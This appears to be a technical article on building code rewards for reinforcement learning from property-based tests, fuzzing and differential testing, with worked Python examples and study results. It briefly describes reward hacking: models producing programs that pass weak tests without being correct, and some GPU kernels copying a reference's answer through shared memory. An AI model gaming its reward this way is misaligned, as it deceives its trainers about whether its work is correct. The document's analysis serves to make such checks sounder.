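# Property-based testing, fuzzing and differential testing as rewards for generated code

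## How a code reward works and what fixed tests miss

Reinforcement learning on code trains a large language model to write programs. The model writes a program for a given task, a computer runs it, and the result determines a number called the reward, which the model learns to increase. The result usually comes from fixed tests, which check the program against the same list of chosen inputs and expected outputs at every run. A wrong program can pass all of these tests, and the model then learns from it as if it were correct.

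Software engineers have older methods that do not depend on a fixed list of tests. Property-based testing checks a general statement about a program on many automatically generated inputs. Differential testing runs two or more programs on the same input and treats a difference in output as evidence of a fault. Fuzzing feeds a program large numbers of random or altered inputs and watches mostly for crashes. People developed all three to find bugs in human-written code. Since 2023 researchers have also applied them to model-written code, first to grade it and later to reward it.

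### The training loop

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a large version of the loop. At each training step the model receives 32 questions and writes 16 answers to each. For a programming task, each answer contains a candidate program. A harness (the code that feeds inputs to a program, collects its outputs and checks them) runs the program against "predefined test cases", and the verdict becomes the reward.

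The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then compares each reward with the other 15 for the same question by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 programs pass and earn 1, while 12 fail and earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each passing program therefore gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failing one −0.58. The update makes the model more likely to write programs like the four that passed and less likely to write programs like the twelve that failed. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, the rewards are identical and the model learns nothing from that question. DeepSeek's run lasted 10,400 steps and produced about 5.3 million answers, including those for mathematics and logic, which is far too many for anyone to read.

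The harness can be short. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) prints one of about twenty lines that writes the candidate program and the tests to a temporary folder, runs the tests, and returns 1 if they all pass or 0 if any fails or three seconds elapse. The book warns that real training needs a hardened sandbox because the harness executes code that nobody has inspected. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published training recipe, uses the same all-or-nothing rule for tasks in which the model issues tens to hundreds of commands before the tests run. It also removes any attempt interrupted by the computing infrastructure, so that these interruptions are not counted as program failures.

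*Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (2026) gives the standard rule as a formula. For a candidate program $C$ and a list $\mathcal{T}$ of inputs $I_j$ with expected outputs $O_j$,

$$R(C,\mathcal{T}) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \mathrm{Exec}(C, I_j) = O_j \text{ for every } (I_j, O_j) \in \mathcal{T} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

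where $\mathrm{Exec}(C, I_j)$ is what the program outputs on that input. The reward is reliable, the paper adds, only when the list is complete and the expected outputs are trustworthy.

*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 50 papers and concluded that running the program gives the most faithful reward for code generation whenever a compiler or tests are available. An alternative is to train a second model to predict whether a program is right. *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (2024) did this because some tasks had too few test cases for a raw pass or fail to be dependable, and the learned reward did clearly better on in-house programming problems. Seven months later, *DeepSeek-R1* went back to tests for reasoning tasks, on the grounds that learned reward models are open to reward hacking in large-scale training. Reward hacking means that the model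 being trained finds answers that score well without being good.

### Two wrong programs with full marks

A small task shows what can go wrong. The function `unique(xs)` takes a list of integers and returns the distinct ones in order of first appearance. The fixed tests are the inputs `[1,1,2]`, `[3,3,3]` and `[]`. Two candidate programs in Python:

```python
def unique(xs):              # candidate A
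    return sorted(set(xs))

def unique(xs):              # candidate B
    out = []
    for x in xs:
        if x and x not in out:
            out.append(x)
    return out
```

Candidate A removes the duplicates and then sorts, so it doesn't preserve the order of appearance. Candidate B is right except that it drops every 0, because Python treats 0 as false in the condition `if x`.

| Input | Right output | Candidate A | Candidate B |
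| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `[1,1,2]` (fixed test) | `[1,2]` | `[1,2]` | `[1,2]` |
| `[3,3,3]` (fixed test) | `[3]` | `[3]` | `[3]` |
| `[]` (fixed test) | `[]` | `[]` | `[]` |
| `[2,1]` | `[2,1]` | `[1,2]` | `[2,1]` |
| `[0,5]` | `[0,5]` | `[0,5]` | `[5]` |

Both programs pass all three tests but are wrong. Only one test contains two different numbers, and they are in ascending order. None contains a 0. If three of the four passing programs in the group above were copies of A or B, each would get the same +1.73 as the correct one.

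A real model has produced a program much like Candidate A. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, examined ChatGPT's solution to a task from HumanEval, a widely used benchmark of 164 Python problems. The task asks for the sorted distinct elements common to two lists. ChatGPT's program sorted the elements correctly but then converted them to a set in its return statement, and a set does not preserve order. The program passed every HumanEval test for the task but failed when both lists were `[6,8,1]`.

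### How often fixed tests get it wrong

The check gives a false pass when it accepts a wrong program and a false fail when it rejects a correct one. Both errors are common, and adding tests does not necessarily fix either.

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured false passes during training. Zhang trained small models (1 to 1.5 billion parameters) using the tests in MBPP, a collection of short Python problems with an average of 3.1 tests each. The rewarded programs were then run on a second set of about 105 automatically generated tests per task, and 8.8% of them failed. On the 77 tasks that an audit before training had marked as leaky, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed, compared with 2.1% on the other 173.

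Failing the larger set did not always mean that the program was wrong. Zhang audited all 2,821 such cases from the main model and confirmed 47.6% as real bugs, with an uncertainty range of 36 to 61%. The other failures came from extra tests that rejected correct code, inputs the task did not allow, disputed conventions and time limits. So about 4% of the rewarded programs were confirmed wrong.

False passes don't average out the way random errors do, because the same wrong program passes the same weak tests each time the model writes it. Zhang cites earlier work in which training tolerated random flips in up to 15% of verdicts, since those flips were redrawn at every attempt. In 11.9% of the groups where at least one program passed, all the passing programs failed the larger test set, so training rewarded only suspect code in those groups.

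It is less clear how much damage this does. Zhang trained a second copy of each model on the larger test set alone, and after 400 steps it scored only 0.20 percentage points higher on unseen tasks. The untrained models were already making the same mistakes, and training appeared to select those mistakes without teaching new ones. At this scale, the better tests mainly made the reward more accurate and added little ability. Zhang makes no claims about bigger models or longer runs.

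Larger tasks have the same problem. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined recorded attempts to fix bugs in existing software. The dataset's builders had kept each attempt because it passed the task's tests, then trained a model on the collection. Rajan ran 873 of these patches alongside the known correct fixes, and 19.4% gave a different answer from the correct fix on a case described in the bug report. Many of those differences were harmless (ordering, formatting), and a language model reviewer judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes. Other model reviews put the figure between 6.4% and 10.5%, and no person checked the labels. One of the wrong fixes left a login component that no longer checked for an encrypted connection or verified signatures.

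Even carefully written tests can miss bugs. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) examined 106 problems from AtCoder, a programming contest site whose official tests are meant to catch subtle mistakes, and found 589 buggy submissions that had been accepted, across 74 of the problems.

False fails get less attention than false passes and may be about as common. *CodeAssay* (2026) regraded 1,890 stored programs after a careful repair of the tests and task descriptions. Of the 170 verdicts that changed, 83 went from pass to fail and 87 from fail to pass. A typical cause of false fails is a test that requires something the task never mentions, such as a particular file name. Such tests were among the defects that prompted *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), in which the maintainers repaired or removed 480 of the benchmark's 731 software repair tasks.

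### Generator, oracle and rule

A fixed test pairs an input with an expected output, both worked out in advance. A randomly generated list such as `[7,-2,0,7]` comes without an expected output, so the check needs another way to judge what `unique` returns. Three separate parts therefore replace the fixed list of tests.

An input generator is code that produces valid test inputs, at random or by a rule. For `unique`, it has to produce lists of integers, which is easy, but the range of the integers matters. A generator that draws numbers from 1 to 100 will never expose candidate B, even after a million lists. A generator that produces inputs the task doesn't allow, such as lists containing text, can cause correct programs to fail.

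A test oracle is whatever decides whether an output is right. Hoffman (1998), in *A Taxonomy for Test Oracles*, used the term for a mechanism that generates the expected results. The wider meaning is useful because some oracles judge an output without ever producing the correct one. The main kinds ask very different things of the person who sets them up:

- A property is a statement that must hold for every valid input and its output, and its author has to write that statement as code precise enough to exclude wrong answers.
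- A reference implementation is a program taken as correct, with which candidate programs are compared, and its author has to supply a trustworthy program and decide when two outputs count as the same.
- Crash detection reports a program that stops abnormally, and its author has to supply only valid inputs and a way to notice the failure.

Crash detection takes the least work, but it is useless for `unique` because neither A nor B ever crashes. Comparing outputs with a trusted slow version of the function would catch A on `[2,1]` and B on `[0,5]`. Whether property-based tests catch them depends on which properties the author thinks of. Both wrong programs satisfy "The output contains no repeats". "The output contains the same values as the input" catches B but not A. Catching A requires another property, that the values are in order of first appearance.

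The third part is a rule that turns the outcomes into a reward. The simplest rule gives 1 if no generated input causes a failure and 0 otherwise.

An input on which a program breaks a property or differs from the reference is a counterexample. One valid counterexample proves a program wrong, but passing tests can't prove it right unless they cover every possible input. *TestJack* (Rajan, 2026), a method for auditing benchmark results, looks for repeatable tests that show a passing program breaking a requirement of the task, which it calls witnesses. To ensure that these are valid, it keeps a generated test only if the known correct solution passes it. The paper reports that this refuted 34.4% of 4,487 passing results on five benchmarks. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) applies the same two requirements to a whole set of tests.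 The set must be sound, meaning that the reference solution passes, and discriminative, meaning that plausible wrong programs fail. Unsound sets produce false fails, and sets that aren't discriminative produce false passes.

### Where the methods come from

McKeeman (1998) gave the classic description of differential testing in *Differential Testing for Software*, drawing on his tests of C compilers at the computer maker DIGITAL. He called judging the result of a test "the ugliest problem in testing". He addressed it by feeding the same generated program to several compilers and looking for disagreement, which uses computer time in place of human effort. One compiler refused the legal expression `1==1==1`, and another crashed on the number `1E1000`. He could identify a crash as a bug without comparing compilers, because "a crash is never the right answer". Disagreements had to be interpreted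 carefully, since the C standard leaves some behaviour open and two compilers can differ while both are correct.

Claessen and Hughes (2000) introduced property-based testing with *QuickCheck*, a tool of about 300 lines for the programming language Haskell. The programmer writes a property as an ordinary function, and the tool tests it on 100 random inputs by default. In one example, QuickCheck could report a counterexample to a deliberately false law about reversing two joined lists after a single test. Claessen and Hughes also let the programmer choose the distribution of inputs, arguing that random testing means little unless one knows that distribution.

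Property-based testing spread to most major languages. In *Property-Based Testing in Practice*, Goldstein, Cutler and colleagues (2024) cite an estimate that Hypothesis, the Python version, had half a million users in 2021. They distinguish property-based testing from fuzzing mainly by how engineers use it. Engineers fuzz complete systems to find crashes and memory errors, and write properties to find logical errors in smaller modules.

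The move to model-written code came in 2023 with EvalPlus, which compares each program with a reference solution on generated inputs. Liu and colleagues used it to find the fault in the ChatGPT program, and the extra tests in Zhang's training experiment come from the same project. Moving from grading to training also removed a safeguard. McKeeman expected a tester to examine each disagreement before anyone called it a bug. In a training run, the verdict is used to update the model directly, so a mistake in the generator or the oracle changes the model before anyone has looked at it.

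## Writing properties, by hand and with a language model

Most properties follow one of a few patterns, so an author rarely has to start from scratch. The table gives a line of Python for each common pattern. Every line tests `unique`, except the one for the round trip. The wrong programs are candidate A, which sorts its output, and candidate B, which drops every 0.

| Kind of property | Line that must hold for every list `xs` | Rejects A | Rejects B |
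| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Round trip | `json.loads(json.dumps(xs)) == xs` | does not apply | does not apply |
| Invariant | `set(unique(xs)) == set(xs)` | no | yes |
| Comparison with a simpler program | `unique(xs) == list(dict.fromkeys(xs))` | yes | yes |
| Relation between two runs | `unique([-x for x in xs]) == [-y for y in unique(xs)]` | yes | no |
| No exception | `unique(xs)` | no | no |

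A round-trip test applies an operation and then its inverse, and checks that the result equals the starting value. `unique` has no inverse because it discards repeats. An invariant is a property that the output must have for every input. Here, the output must contain the same values as the input. The comparison works because a Python dictionary keeps each key once, in the order the keys were first inserted.

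A metamorphic property relates the outputs of two runs, so a tester can check it without knowing the right answer for either. Here, negating every number in the input should negate every number in the output. Candidate A returns `[1,2]` for `[1,2]`, so it should return `[-1,-2]` for `[-1,-2]`, but it sorts the numbers into `[-2,-1]`. Candidate B passes because negating 0 changes nothing. Adding 1 to every input number should also add 1 to every output number. This property catches B, which returns `[]` for `[0]` but `[1]` for `[1]`, and misses A.

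De Oliveira, Corgozinho and colleagues (2026), in *Property-based testing in Python*, classified 367 property-based tests from open-source projects by hand. The most common kind, at 30%, compared code with a trusted implementation. They also tried Ghostwriter, a tool included with Hypothesis that fills in templates for several of these kinds of test. It could fully produce only 37 of 203 real tests, so a person or, more recently, a language model still has to do most of the work.

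### Soundness and strength

A property is sound if no correct program breaks it, and strong if few wrong programs satisfy it.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Superficial Tests*, put this in terms of sets. Let $S$ be the set of correct input-output pairs and $A_\varphi$ the set of pairs that a property $\varphi$ accepts. The property is sound if $S \subseteq A_\varphi$, and it is strong if $A_\varphi$ contains little besides $S$. For several sound properties $\varphi_1, \dots, \varphi_n$,

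$$S \subseteq \bigcap_{i=1}^{n} A_{\varphi_i} \subseteq A_{\varphi_j} \quad \text{for any } j,$$

so adding a sound property can only make the check stronger or leave it as it was. Their example is sorting. A program that ignores the values and returns 0, 1, 2 and so on satisfies "the output is in ascending order". A program that reverses its input satisfies "the output has the same elements". Only a correct sort satisfies both on every input.

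Adding properties is also risky, because a single unsound one makes the whole check reject correct programs. If five properties each have a 95% chance of being sound, and their errors are independent, the chance that all five are sound is only 77%.

For `unique`, "no repeats" and "same set of elements" are both sound, but together they still accept candidate A. They leave the order open, so for a list with $k$ distinct values they accept $k!$ different outputs. For `[7,-2,0,7]` that means six outputs, of which only `[7,-2,0]` is right. "Order of first appearance" removes the other five and fixes the output completely:

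```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

@given(st.lists(st.integers(-5, 5)))
def test_unique(xs):
    ys = unique(list(xs))
    assert len(ys) == len(set(ys))      # no repeats
    assert set(ys) == set(xs)           # same set of elements
    firsts = [xs.index(y) for y in ys]
    assert firsts == sorted(firsts)     # order of first appearance
```

The test passes `unique` a copy of the list. Without the copy, a program that emptied `xs` and returned an empty list would satisfy all three assertions, because they would have only empty lists to check.

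Writing three properties is a lot of work when one comparison with `list(dict.fromkeys(xs))` would be enough. Properties are more useful when an answer is easier to check than to compute, or when a task has many right answers and no single program can list them.

### How a model writes them

Several recent systems have a language model write the properties. They differ in detail, but most of them use some version of these steps:

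1. The model derives claims from the specification. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, tell it to use only claims with support in the documentation, the comments or the way other code calls the function, and not to add properties that merely seem true.
2. The model turns each claim into an executable test with an input generator. Li and colleagues' system first reads the function's own error checks to learn which inputs are valid. For a covariance function, it infers two lists of equal length with at least two elements.
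3. The harness runs the test on behaviour known to be right. In Property-Generated Solver, which He, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Use Property-Based Testing to Bridge LLM Code Generation and Validation*, built, a property must accept every example output in the task description.
4. The harness runs the test on behaviour known to be wrong. He and colleagues use wrong outputs from the model's earlier attempts. Li and colleagues ask for a new program that is wrong on purpose but still satisfies the property.
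5. The model repairs the properties that failed either check, or discards them. If a deliberately wrong program got through, the model has to write something stronger.

Asking for wrong programs leads to stronger tests. Li and colleagues measured strength with planted bugs, small faults that a tool inserts into correct code. Tests from the open model Qwen3-80B caught 68.2% of 695 planted bugs in 82 library functions when the model was simply prompted for tests, and 78.0% when it was used inside the full system. In a separate comparison with three models, removing the step that writes wrong programs lowered test strength by between 7.5 and 11.6 percentage points.

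Checking properties against known-good behaviour catches some misreadings of a task but misses others. If a model takes "distinct" to mean "appearing only once" and writes `all(xs.count(y) == 1 for y in unique(xs))`, the property fails on the fixed test that maps `[1,1,2]` to `[1,2]`, so the filter drops it. But if the model assumes the output is in ascending order, the unsound property survives, because the expected outputs of all three fixed tests are ascending. It then rejects the correct program on `[2,1]` and accepts candidate A. Running the property on a correct program with varied inputs would expose the mistake, but a task with only three examples doesn't include a correct program.

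### How often the properties are right

Early results, from models that are now several generations old, were poor. *Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?* (Vikram, 2023) tested models of the GPT-4 generation on 40 functions from Python libraries. The best model produced correct tests for 21% of the properties that the documentation supported. *From Prompts to Properties* (2025) applied properties to programs written by StarCoder and CodeLlama and found that the extraction step missed 9 to 13% of the constraints.

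Newer models do better, but they vary widely. Li and colleagues had three reviewers check 20 tests from each of four systems, counting a test as valid only if it ran and all its properties were correct. DeepSeek-V3.2 produced 13 valid tests, GPT-5 with document retrieval 14, Li and colleagues' own system 19, and Claude Code, a commercial coding agent, all 20. But Claude Code's tests caught fewer planted bugs than those from Li and colleagues' system (70.8% against 78.0%). The researchers suspect a trade-off, with cautious properties usually sound but weaker.

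Other studies ran model-written properties on published software to find out how many of the failures were real bugs. Maaz and colleagues gave an agent 933 modules from 100 popular Python packages. The agent ran its own tests and reconsidered each failure before reporting it, which left 984 reports. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, October 2026) went beyond Python libraries and tested ten large programs, including the compilers GCC and Clang and the database PostgreSQL. It gave Claude Opus 5 the prompts from Maaz's agent and from Vikram's earlier system. The main difference between the two systems is that only the agent runs and revises its tests.

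| Failures examined by people | Number | Real bugs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw test failures, Vikram's system (Naziri and colleagues) | 30 | 4 (13%) |
| Raw test failures, Maaz's agent (Naziri and colleagues) | 30 | 9 (30%) |
| Reports after the agent's own review (Maaz and colleagues) | 50 | 28 (56%) |
| The highest-scoring reports (Maaz and colleagues) | 21 | 18 (86%) |

The samples are small, so the gap between 13% and 30% could be chance, and the rows come from different models and programs. Still, the share of real bugs is much higher where a person or another pass of the model has sorted the failures first. Naziri and colleagues filed 180 bug reports after a model filtered the failures and they read each remaining candidate. By the time of writing, maintainers had confirmed 109 and rejected 3, and the rest were pending. Of the confirmed bugs, 65 were new and 44 duplicated other people's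 reports.

A training run has no such sorting, but the raw rates probably exaggerate the problem, because popular packages contain few bugs and programs written during training contain many. Suppose one property in 20 is unsound and fails every correct program, while the rest catch every bug. Then 29% of failures are real if 2% of programs are wrong, and 95% are real if half are wrong. The remaining errors would still be serious for the affected tasks, because an unsound property penalizes every correct program the model writes for that task.

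Repairing false alarms can also weaken a test. In one session in Naziri and colleagues' study, the agent found and reported a failure in PyTorch's `ifftshift` function, but its final test no longer generated the inputs that had caused it. In training, only the final test would count, so the finding would be lost. Rewarding a model for passing properties it wrote itself is also risky, because weak properties are easier to pass.

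In the same study, only 24 of the 180 reported bugs were crashes, uncaught exceptions or hangs. The other 156 were wrong results, which crash detection alone would miss. Naziri and colleagues also found that 78% of the properties were stated in documentation. A training task with a two-sentence description gives a model much less to derive properties from than a compiler manual does.

Some documented behaviour is hard to check because the program's output does not show it. For example, the job scheduler cronie does not print whether it read a line as a setting or as a job. The agent tested this using cronie's limit of 1,000 settings. It wrote 1,000 settings, added the line in question and checked for an error, which would mean that cronie had read the line as a setting. Tasks that involve writing a single function rarely need such workarounds, because the function returns its result.

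### What properties catch in generated programs

X-PBT applies model-written properties to programs that a model wrote and that passed the fixed tests. Holloway, Wang and colleagues presented it in *Can LLMs Test Their Own Code?* at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026. They used programs that Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 wrote for the benchmarks HumanEval and MBPP+, an extended version of MBPP. Between 2.8% and 15.3% of the programs that passed the unit tests failed a model-written property. On MBPP+, 3.6% to 7.4% of the programs that also passed the private tests failed one.

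Some of the failures counted in these rates may come from an incorrect property rather than a bug in the program. When Zhang audited a comparable set of failures, from extra tests with expected outputs, slightly under half were real bugs. If a similar share of X-PBT's failures were real bugs, the private tests on MBPP+ would miss bugs in roughly 2 to 4% of the programs they accept. That gap would be modest, but it would remain even after testing with a much larger suite.

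A manual audit in Holloway and colleagues' study found that 26% of the property failures exposed bugs in the benchmarks' own reference solutions. The usual soundness filter, a rule like TestJack's, would discard any property that the reference solution breaks, including these correct ones. The filter is probably still worth having for a training reward, because an unsound property does harm on every attempt. But it also preserves any mistakes in the reference, so someone should review the rejected properties before discarding them.

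In Property-Generated Solver, one agent writes a program, another writes up to five properties and a script to generate 20 extra inputs, and the first agent then gets up to five rounds to fix any failures. He et al. report relative gains of 23.1% to 37.3% over test-driven methods, but only on problems that were hard for the models without feedback. Over whole benchmarks, the system beat the best competing method by 1.3 to 6.8 percentage points. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, the strongest of the three models solved 64.4% unaided, 72.5% with the best competing method and 74.5% with properties.

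The shortest failing input was the most useful feedback. The agent solved 74.5% of problems when it saw that input and 71.5% when it saw the longest. The properties' verdicts were accurate enough to improve programs that had already benefited from the example tests. However, the models' weights did not change, so these results do not show how well properties would work as a reward.

### Are properties easier to get right than expected outputs?

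The usual argument for having a model write properties instead of expected outputs is that it would get the outputs wrong. He et al. illustrate this with prime factorization. The correct output for 12 is `[2,2,3]`, but a model that misses repeated factors may write both a program that returns `[2,3]` and a test that expects it, so the wrong program passes. They call this a "cycle of self-deception". The property "the factors multiply to the original number" catches the error, because 2 × 3 is 6, not 12.

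Their example check contains that property and one other, that the factors are in ascending order. Both properties are sound, but together they are too weak, because a program that returns `[N]` for every number `N` satisfies them. For example, `[12]` is in order and multiplies to 12. The check also needs to require that every factor is prime, which leaves only one possible output for each number.

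The measurements have a similar weakness. On LiveCodeBench, He and colleagues compared how often DeepSeek-Coder-V2 wrote a correct program at the first attempt with how often it wrote an accurate check:

| Difficulty | Correct program | Accurate check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 62.4% | 82.4% |
| Medium | 17.5% | 62.8% |
| Hard | 1.1% | 48.9% |

A program has to get the whole task right, while an accurate check may cover only part of it, so the comparison favours checks. It also leaves out expected outputs, which properties are supposed to replace. About half of the checks for hard problems were wrong, which is far too many to use them as a reward without further filtering.

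Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026) test this more directly in *PBT-Bench*. They planted 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries and asked models to write tests that exposed them, using only the documentation. One prompt asked for properties and the other asked for tests in general, which in practice meant chosen examples. They then sampled cases where the models had missed a bug. With examples, 59% of the misses came from a wrong expected value and another 32% from too few or badly chosen inputs. With properties, most misses came from the input generator. In 31% the test discarded the inputs that would have triggered the bug, and in another 31% the generator's range did not include them.

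This supports the claim about expected outputs, but it also shows that the difficulty moves to generating inputs. In a reward, a wrong expected value fails correct programs, while an input generator that never triggers the bug lets incorrect programs pass. Replacing examples with properties would therefore exchange some false fails for false passes, which are harder to notice because nothing appears to have gone wrong.

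Properties did not help every model. For the eight models in the original comparison, the change in the share of bugs found ranged from a loss of 8.0 percentage points to a gain of 24.5. Claude Opus 4.8, which Jing and colleagues added later, gained 41.9 points, mostly because the general prompt let the model stop after exposing one bug. The best result with properties was 83.4%, from Claude Sonnet 4.6. All the planted bugs were of a kind that properties can catch, so the figures would probably be lower on real software.

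Property-based and example-based tests may be about equally strong once the incorrect ones are removed. Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases*, tried both on 16 faulty HumanEval solutions, excluding tests with wrong properties or wrong expected outputs. Properties and examples each caught 11 of the 16, and together they caught 13. Jing and colleagues also found, on a larger scale, that combining tests caught more bugs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reliably found 86.8% of the planted bugs with properties, and adding its tests from the general prompt raised this to 95.1%. A reward that already has trustworthy fixed tests should therefore keep them and add properties.

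### When the code and the property share a misreading

The strongest objection to model-written properties is that a model can make the same mistake in the property as in the code. A model that wrongly believes `unique` should return a sorted list may write both candidate A and the property `unique(xs) == sorted(unique(xs))`. On this task, the reward would then favor the wrong program and penalize the right one.

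Property-Generated Solver offers limited protection against mistakes shared by a program and the properties used to test it. He et al. describe its standard of correctness as independent of the biases in code generation. But the results appear to come from one model writing both the programs and the properties, and the prompt that asks for properties includes the candidate program as well as the task, so the model may copy the program's assumptions. Leaving the program out of that prompt would be an easy improvement, though it wouldn't help with a mistake that the model makes every time it reads the task.

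X-PBT responds by having different models write the properties. Holloway and colleagues ran a round-robin evaluation across the property-writing models and concluded that the failure rates were not an artefact of a model judging its own code. This is good evidence against the objection that the results depend on a model being unusually lenient or harsh towards its own programs. It is weaker evidence against a misreading that all the models share, because if every model misreads an unclear sentence in the same way, rotating them changes nothing and the failure rate stays low.

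One example from Li and colleagues' study is a property for `compare`, an internal function of the mathematics library SymPy. According to its documentation, `compare` returns "<" if `a < b`, "=" if they are equal and ">" otherwise. The model interpreted this as ordinary ordering and wrote a property that required `compare` to rank $x^2$ below $x^3$. The function actually sorts expressions into broad classes of growth, in which all positive powers of $x$ count as equal. The property matched the documentation but was unsound, and a second model could easily have written the same one.

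People don't always agree on these cases either. Two researchers on Maaz and colleagues' study independently judged whether bug reports were valid. Their agreement was 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and they settled their differences by discussion. In one reported case, the `easter()` function in the date library python-dateutil returned dates that were not Sundays. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the function can use a different calendar, but admitted that the behaviour was confusing.

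Using several models helps most when the specification is clear and one model has misread it. When the specification is ambiguous, the check needs information from outside it, such as more worked examples, an answer from the task's author or a program the author already trusts.

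## Comparing a program with a reference implementation

A trusted program settles many questions that a task description leaves open, because it gives an output for every input it accepts. If the description of `unique` omitted order, `list(dict.fromkeys(xs))` would still return `[2,1]` for `[2,1]`, and candidate A's output would still differ. Comparing outputs can mislead, however, because two correct programs may give different outputs, and a candidate may give the same wrong output as the reference.

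### One comparison, step by step

Much of the recent experience comes from translating programs from C, an older language in which memory errors are easy to make, into Rust, a newer one that rules most of them out. The original C program serves as the reference for the Rust translation. A full check has six steps:

1. The harness builds both programs for the same kind of machine. Compiler settings matter here. By default, an integer that grows too large stops a Rust program in a debug build but wraps around silently in a release build.
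2. It runs both programs on the same input, in separate processes and with a time limit.
3. It collects every observable output. For a function, these are the return value and any changes to the arguments. For a command-line program, they are the printed text, the error messages, the files it wrote and the exit code, a number that is 0 when the program reports success.
4. It normalizes the outputs, which means removing differences that don't matter for the task, such as extra spaces.
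5. It compares them. A crash or timeout in the candidate program alone counts as a fault. If the reference crashes, the harness discards the input, as McKeeman's system did.
6. It confirms any difference by running both programs again and checking that the input was valid.

Running the candidate and the reference in separate processes is somewhat slower than running them in one. Weiss, Hecking-Harbusch and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering*, call the C and Rust functions from a single process, so their fuzzer can try many inputs without starting two programs each time. Their harness has to convert values between the two languages' types, and it ignores a crash unless the Rust code alone caused it. Sharing a process is reasonable for a translator but riskier in training, because a candidate program that shares memory with the reference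 may be able to copy its answer, as some GPU kernels (programs for graphics chips) have done.

Normalizing outputs too much hides faults. Sorting both outputs is right when a task allows any order, but for `unique` it would turn candidate A's `[1,2]` and the reference's `[2,1]` into the same list, and candidate A would pass on every input.

Rerunning tests removes intermittent differences. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) compares model-written bug fixes with the human fixes for the same bugs, and runs each test that separates them 20 times on both versions. The test counts only if one version passes all 20 runs and the other fails at least one. On average, 29.6% of the model-written fixes that had passed the benchmark's own tests differed from the human fix on such a test. The researchers inspected 77 of these fixes and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct,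 but could not decide about the other 51. A reward that failed all 77 would have been wrong about at least 4 and possibly as many as 55.

*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) treats a difference as strong evidence only when the input meets the task's preconditions and the expected behaviour follows from the requirement. Otherwise, the difference is a reason for someone to look more closely. When the check is used as a training reward, whoever writes it has to deal with harmless differences in advance.

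### Problems with the reference

A reference can be wrong. *SciCode-Verified* (Hu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) audited SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming that compares each program's results with stored reference answers. The audit found 262 defects in the 64 problems that could be repaired, and 192 of those defects caused the benchmark to reject correct programs. After the corrections, twelve models solved 84–98% of subproblems, up from 45–60%. Part of the rise probably comes from clearer task descriptions rather than fairer grading, since many corrections added missing details to the descriptions.

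In 33 cases the stored answer was wrong. One came from a formula with a wrong sign, so its matrix was not unitary (length-preserving), as the correct matrix must be. Testing the reference against known properties can therefore expose its mistakes, as X-PBT did with benchmark solutions.

Another remedy is to add a second reference. Fu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Klear-CodeTest*, built tests for reinforcement learning from contest problems that had at least two accepted solutions. They ran both solutions on each generated input and kept the input only if the outputs were identical. This takes little compute and needs no human judgement, but it discards some of the most useful inputs, because two good programmers' solutions are most likely to differ on hard cases. Programs can also agree on a wrong result, as in the cases of floating-point rounding that Cuoq (2013) discussed in *The problem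 with differential testing*, where all the C compilers compared make the same error.

When the task is to translate a program, the original is correct by definition, because the translation must preserve its behaviour, including its bugs. If the task is instead described in words, the reference implementation is only one attempt at it and may contain bugs, so a candidate program that corrects one should not lose the reward.

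A reference can also have no right answer for some inputs. C leaves the result of certain operations undefined, so a compiler may do anything with them. Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* gives a C function that returns `n + 1`, which three leading models all translated into Python as `n + 1`. If `n` is the largest value that C's `int` type can hold, the addition is undefined in C, while Python returns the next integer. No translation can be right or wrong on that input, and a harness that compares the two outputs there is checking the Python program against whatever the compiler happened to produce.

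McKeeman dealt with this by running each suspicious test a second time. His system replaced every arithmetic operator with a function that first checked whether the operation was legal, and it dropped the test if any check failed. Today compilers can add such checks, called sanitizers. One kind stops a program when it makes an error such as reading outside its memory, and another stops it at undefined arithmetic. Sanitizers miss some cases, so it also helps to build the reference with several compilers or settings and discard inputs on which the builds disagree. Li and Su (2023), in *Finding Unstable Code via Compiler-Driven Differential Testing*, used comparisons between compilers to find unstable code, including 36 cases that sanitizers cannot detect.

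Sometimes the only trustworthy reference is too slow for large inputs. A program that tries every possibility is often easier to write than an efficient one, and a language model may be able to write only the first. *HARDTESTGEN* (2025) gives the example of an AtCoder problem about rearranging two rows of cards, which allows rows of 200,000 cards. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could not solve it directly, but wrote a brute-force program that gives valid answers for rows of up to 10 cards.

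When the reference is too slow to run on large inputs, the usual remedy is to compare outputs only on small ones, which expose most logic errors. Small inputs don't expose faults that depend on size, such as an integer overflow or a running time of hours. To catch these, the harness can use a faster reference that has matched the slow one on many small inputs. If no faster reference exists, the harness can check that the candidate finishes in time and satisfies any properties that are quick to test.

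### Correct outputs that differ and wrong ones that match

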